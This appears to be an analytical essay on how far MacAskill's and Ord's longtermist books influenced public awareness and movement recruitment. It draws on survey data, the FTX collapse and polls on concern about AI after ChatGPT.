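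The newspaper put a dagger beside MacAskill's book, meaning that some shops had reported bulk orders. Some of these were for events where he was appearing, and others came from university groups that had ordered copies in early summer for their autumn reading groups. His team wanted big early orders so that the publisher would print enough copies, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had run short at its launch and a reprint can take over a month. The team said that bulk orders made up a minority of sales, which could mean any share below half.

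Even an exact sales figure wouldn't measure how many minds the book changed, because some buyers never open a book and many of those who ordered this one in the spring already agreed with it. Media coverage is a worse measure, since a hostile article counts the same as a friendly one and a summary can miss the point. The bestseller list's one-line description called the book a philosopher's advice on making sure that civilisation would rebound after a collapse, which is one of its subjects but would have taught a reader nothing about longtermism. To measure changed beliefs, a researcher would have to question people before and after they read the book, and compare them with similar people who read something else. Nobody seems to have done this for either book.

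### How many people had heard of the ideas

In April 2022, four months before MacAskill's book came out, Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 American adults for *How many people have heard of effective altruism* and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents ticked the terms they had heard of on a list, nearly all of them unrelated to the movement. About 19 per cent ticked "effective altruism" and were then asked to explain it in their own words. The researchers estimated that 6.7 per cent of adults had probably heard of the term, and that 2.6 per cent could give an answer that someone new to the idea would be very unlikely to produce. Such an answer might mention using evidence and reason to do the most good with one's donations or career.

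Even 2.6 per cent may be too high, because many people can guess what "effective altruism" means from the two words, and some seem to have looked it up. The list also included "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term that only 2.8 per cent of the whole sample claimed to know, compared with 10.4 per cent of those who passed the strict test.

Rethink Priorities repeated the exercise after the book's publicity campaign.

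| Survey of US adults | People asked | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Passed the looser test | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 1,300, split between two question formats | 16% | about 3% | about 1% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

The fall may not be real, because the researchers made their checks stricter over time. But if the campaign had made the movement widely known, the numbers should have risen, and they didn't.

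In 2023 the polling company YouGov reported a higher figure, with 22 per cent of a sample of 1,000 Americans familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, Rethink Priorities' reply, considers it exceptionally unlikely that this figure is accurate. YouGov did not check whether people knew what the term meant, and Rethink Priorities had found that more than 12 per cent of Americans would claim to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase its staff had made up.

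In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, 5 per cent of adults claimed to have heard of longtermism, compared with 8 per cent for "globally neutral advocacy", a made-up phrase. There seems to be no comparable national figure from before the campaign, so the survey can't show whether awareness of the term changed. MacAskill's name allows a rough comparison. In April 2022, 2.1 per cent of adults said they had heard of him. Three years later, after the magazine profiles and *The Daily Show*, 1 to 2 per cent did, about the same share as claimed to have heard of a made-up person.

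National polls are poorly suited to measuring a book's influence on its readers, though. If 100,000 Americans read *What We Owe the Future*, or about one adult in 2,600, a survey of 5,600 people would include about two of them. The results would look the same even if MacAskill had persuaded every reader. The surveys do show that the larger ambition of making longtermism a household word was not met.

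His likely readers also differed from the general public. In the April 2022 survey, 11.7 per cent of people with a graduate degree passed the looser test, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who had stopped at high school. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* reported that 7.4 per cent of surveyed students could explain effective altruism accurately enough to count. A book could have a large effect in such groups without noticeably changing the national average, but detecting it would require surveying the same kinds of people before and after publication.

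### What brings people into the movement

Effective altruists survey themselves every year or two and ask where each person first heard of the movement. In *EA Survey 2022*, which more than 3,500 people answered, 22.6 per cent had heard of it from someone they knew, 13.5 per cent through 80,000 Hours, and 13.1 per cent from a book, article or blog post. Among the books, people named Peter Singer's most often by a wide margin, followed by MacAskill's first book, *Doing Good Better*, and then *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

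By the 2024 survey, *What We Owe the Future* had been out for two years and *The Precipice* for four. Of the 111 people who said a particular book had introduced them to the movement, about 33 named *Doing Good Better*, 23 named Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, and five named the Harry Potter story. Neither longtermist book was among the most common answers, so probably no more than a handful of people named either.

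The newest members were also less likely than older ones to have first heard of the movement through a book, article or blog post. About 9 per cent of the latest group to join had done so, while almost 25 per cent had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, which ran its own advertising. A commenter under the 2022 results put the organisation's marketing spending that year at $2.6 million.

MacAskill's campaign may have worked better through other people's programmes and articles than through the book. In the 2024 survey, 136 people had first heard of effective altruism on a podcast. Half of them named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, and fewer named Tim Ferriss's and Ezra Klein's shows. *Will MacAskill Media for WWOTF*, an early version of a supporter's list of the coverage, lists him on all three in 2022. But Harris had been promoting the movement for years, and podcasts brought in a smaller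 share of the people who joined after 2022 than of those who joined before. Three people had first heard of the movement from the *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill, and three others from articles about the FTX scandal.

These surveys may understate the influence of books, because what introduces people to an idea isn't always what convinces them. Someone might hear of effective altruism from a friend, join a student group, and only decide to work on AI after reading *The Precipice*. Books get more credit when surveys ask about later influence. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 21.5 per cent of respondents counted books among the things that had most increased their ability to do good. In 2024, 36 per cent of highly engaged members said that a book had been important in getting them involved, twice the share among less engaged members. Neither figure separates Ord's and MacAskill's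 books from all the others. Groups also seem to have more influence than books on each person they reach. In the 2022 survey, highly engaged members credited groups considerably more often than books, although more of them had read one of the movement's books than had been to a group.

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people from the narrower group whose careers matter most to longtermists. Most of them worked on longtermist causes or were interested in doing so. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that, when respondents could also credit conversations with particular people, they gave about 40 per cent of the credit for their own usefulness to organisations, 30 per cent to those people, 15 per cent to books and other writing, and 10 per cent to groups and discussion sites. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer were the most influential writers, and each had about as much influence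 as some organisations.

So books can recruit longtermists, but Rose thinks most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, before *The Precipice* or *What We Owe the Future* was published. Nearly all the respondents were also people who had stayed, so the survey largely missed anyone a book had put off. The interviews in *How to become an AI safety researcher* have the same limitation. Three of the researchers said *Superintelligence* was particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, but it was one of the few books on the subject when they became interested.

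Popular philosophy may also be a poor way to reach people who already build AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites earlier research in which machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by other machine learning researchers. Its own survey found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety worried least about catastrophe. This could be because reading about AI safety made the others worry, or because they read about it when they were already worried.

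Members of the movement had begun changing their priorities years before either book came out. *EA Survey 2020* found that their rating of AI risk had risen since 2015 while their rating of global poverty had fallen, and *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* found that AI risk was still rising in 2022. Part of the change may have come from new members replacing old ones. Ord's book, at least, encouraged the same shift.

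### Free copies and reading groups

Longtermists gave away copies of both books because they expected a few readers to change careers. They sent Ord's book to new subscribers to the 80,000 Hours newsletter and MacAskill's to student groups.

People who read a book in a reading group also make friends and meet someone they can ask about jobs, and these contacts may matter more than the text. The movement's standard introductory course, for which the Centre for Effective Altruism drafted the curriculum, has eight sessions. Participants do the required reading, and sometimes an exercise, before each session and then discuss it with others. By the end, they are supposed to have started thinking about what they might do themselves.

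Student groups seem to recruit effectively. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked people to list the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 25 per cent named a university group and 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours. The funder was partly checking the results of its own grants, so the survey probably included many people those grants had reached. The answers also don't show what the free books contributed, because a student who read *What We Owe the Future* in a group would probably name the group.

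The grants could still have been worth the money even if they recruited few readers. Open Philanthropy's grants for student copies of MacAskill's book totaled about $113,000, enough for roughly 4,500 copies. If one reader in fifty went on to work on reducing existential risk, the movement gained 90 recruits at about $1,250 each, far less than an employer usually spends on hiring a specialist. If only one in 5,000 did, it gained one recruit or none. Nobody has published a follow-up of the recipients that would show which rate is closer to the truth. A follow-up would need to check on them years later, because one commenter on the student survey had found that most members of university groups drift away into ordinary careers.

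### The collapse of FTX

*What We Owe the Future* had been on sale in the United States for less than three months when FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Because MacAskill had been close to Sam Bankman-Fried for a decade, people who read the book that winter would have found it hard to separate its argument from the scandal.

In December, *DevExplains* (Lynch, 2022), an article for the development news site Devex, said that longtermism had "taken something of a beating" in the press. United Nations officials wanted to keep their distance from effective altruism. One said that a proposed UN Futures Lab would look five to ten years ahead, not thousands or millions. The campaign for *What We Owe the Future* had worked hard to make the word "longtermism" famous, but within four months diplomats who favored planning ahead were finding it awkward.

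The general public was much more familiar with the scandal than with the book. In 2025, 20 per cent of American adults said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16 per cent said they had heard of FTX. People who passed a strict test by explaining effective altruism clearly rated it 4.4 on average if they knew about FTX and 5.6 if they didn't. This fits with FTX having hurt the movement's reputation, but only about 1 per cent of the sample passed the test, so the comparison rests on a few dozen people. Those who follow financial news may also have had other reasons for disliking the movement. Still, 65 to 70 per cent of people who knew about effective altruism viewed it positively in 2025. *Pulse 2024* reported a closer split in the previous survey, from July to September 2024, when 51 per cent of those who passed the strict test were positive and 38 per cent were negative.

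Nobody seems to have measured attitudes to longtermism between August and November 2022, so it is impossible to say how much goodwill *What We Owe the Future* had won or how much of that the FTX scandal destroyed. Membership figures don't help much. About 40 per cent fewer people answered the movement's survey in 2024 than in 2022, possibly because of the scandal, but the number had also been low in 2020, at just over 2,000, before it recovered.

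### ChatGPT and the polls on AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX's bankruptcy. By the following summer, the dangers of AI were a common subject in newspapers and parliaments. Both books had discussed AI takeover, but that does not by itself show that they prepared the public for this.

The books probably did not change public opinion about AI, because concern barely rose until after MacAskill's campaign had ended. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. By then the campaign was over, but ChatGPT was only about two weeks old and most people had never used it. The share rose to 52 per cent in August 2023 and was still 50 per cent in June 2025.

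Public concern about AI barely changed during the period that included the whole campaign for *What We Owe the Future*. It rose by fourteen points soon afterwards, when people could try the technology and hear AI scientists warn about it. Pew's question covers lost jobs and fake pictures as well as extinction, so it measures worry about AI in general. Both of the early polls came after *The Precipice*, so Ord's book could have had an effect in 2020 that they don't show. But there is little sign of one in the research MacAskill saw before his own book came out, in which the public ranked AI last among about ten risks the government should prepare for.

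Name recognition also followed the technology. Between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, the share of American adults who had heard of OpenAI rose from 55 to 62 per cent. The share who had heard of MacAskill or Bostrom did not change, and was about the same as the share who said they had heard of a made-up name.

The books may have had a slower effect through the people they helped to recruit. A student who read *The Precipice* in 2020 could have been working at an AI safety organisation by 2023, when reporters suddenly wanted people to explain how more advanced AI might become dangerous. The recruitment surveys aren't enough to confirm that this happened often, and most researchers who were well known by then had joined the field before either book came out.
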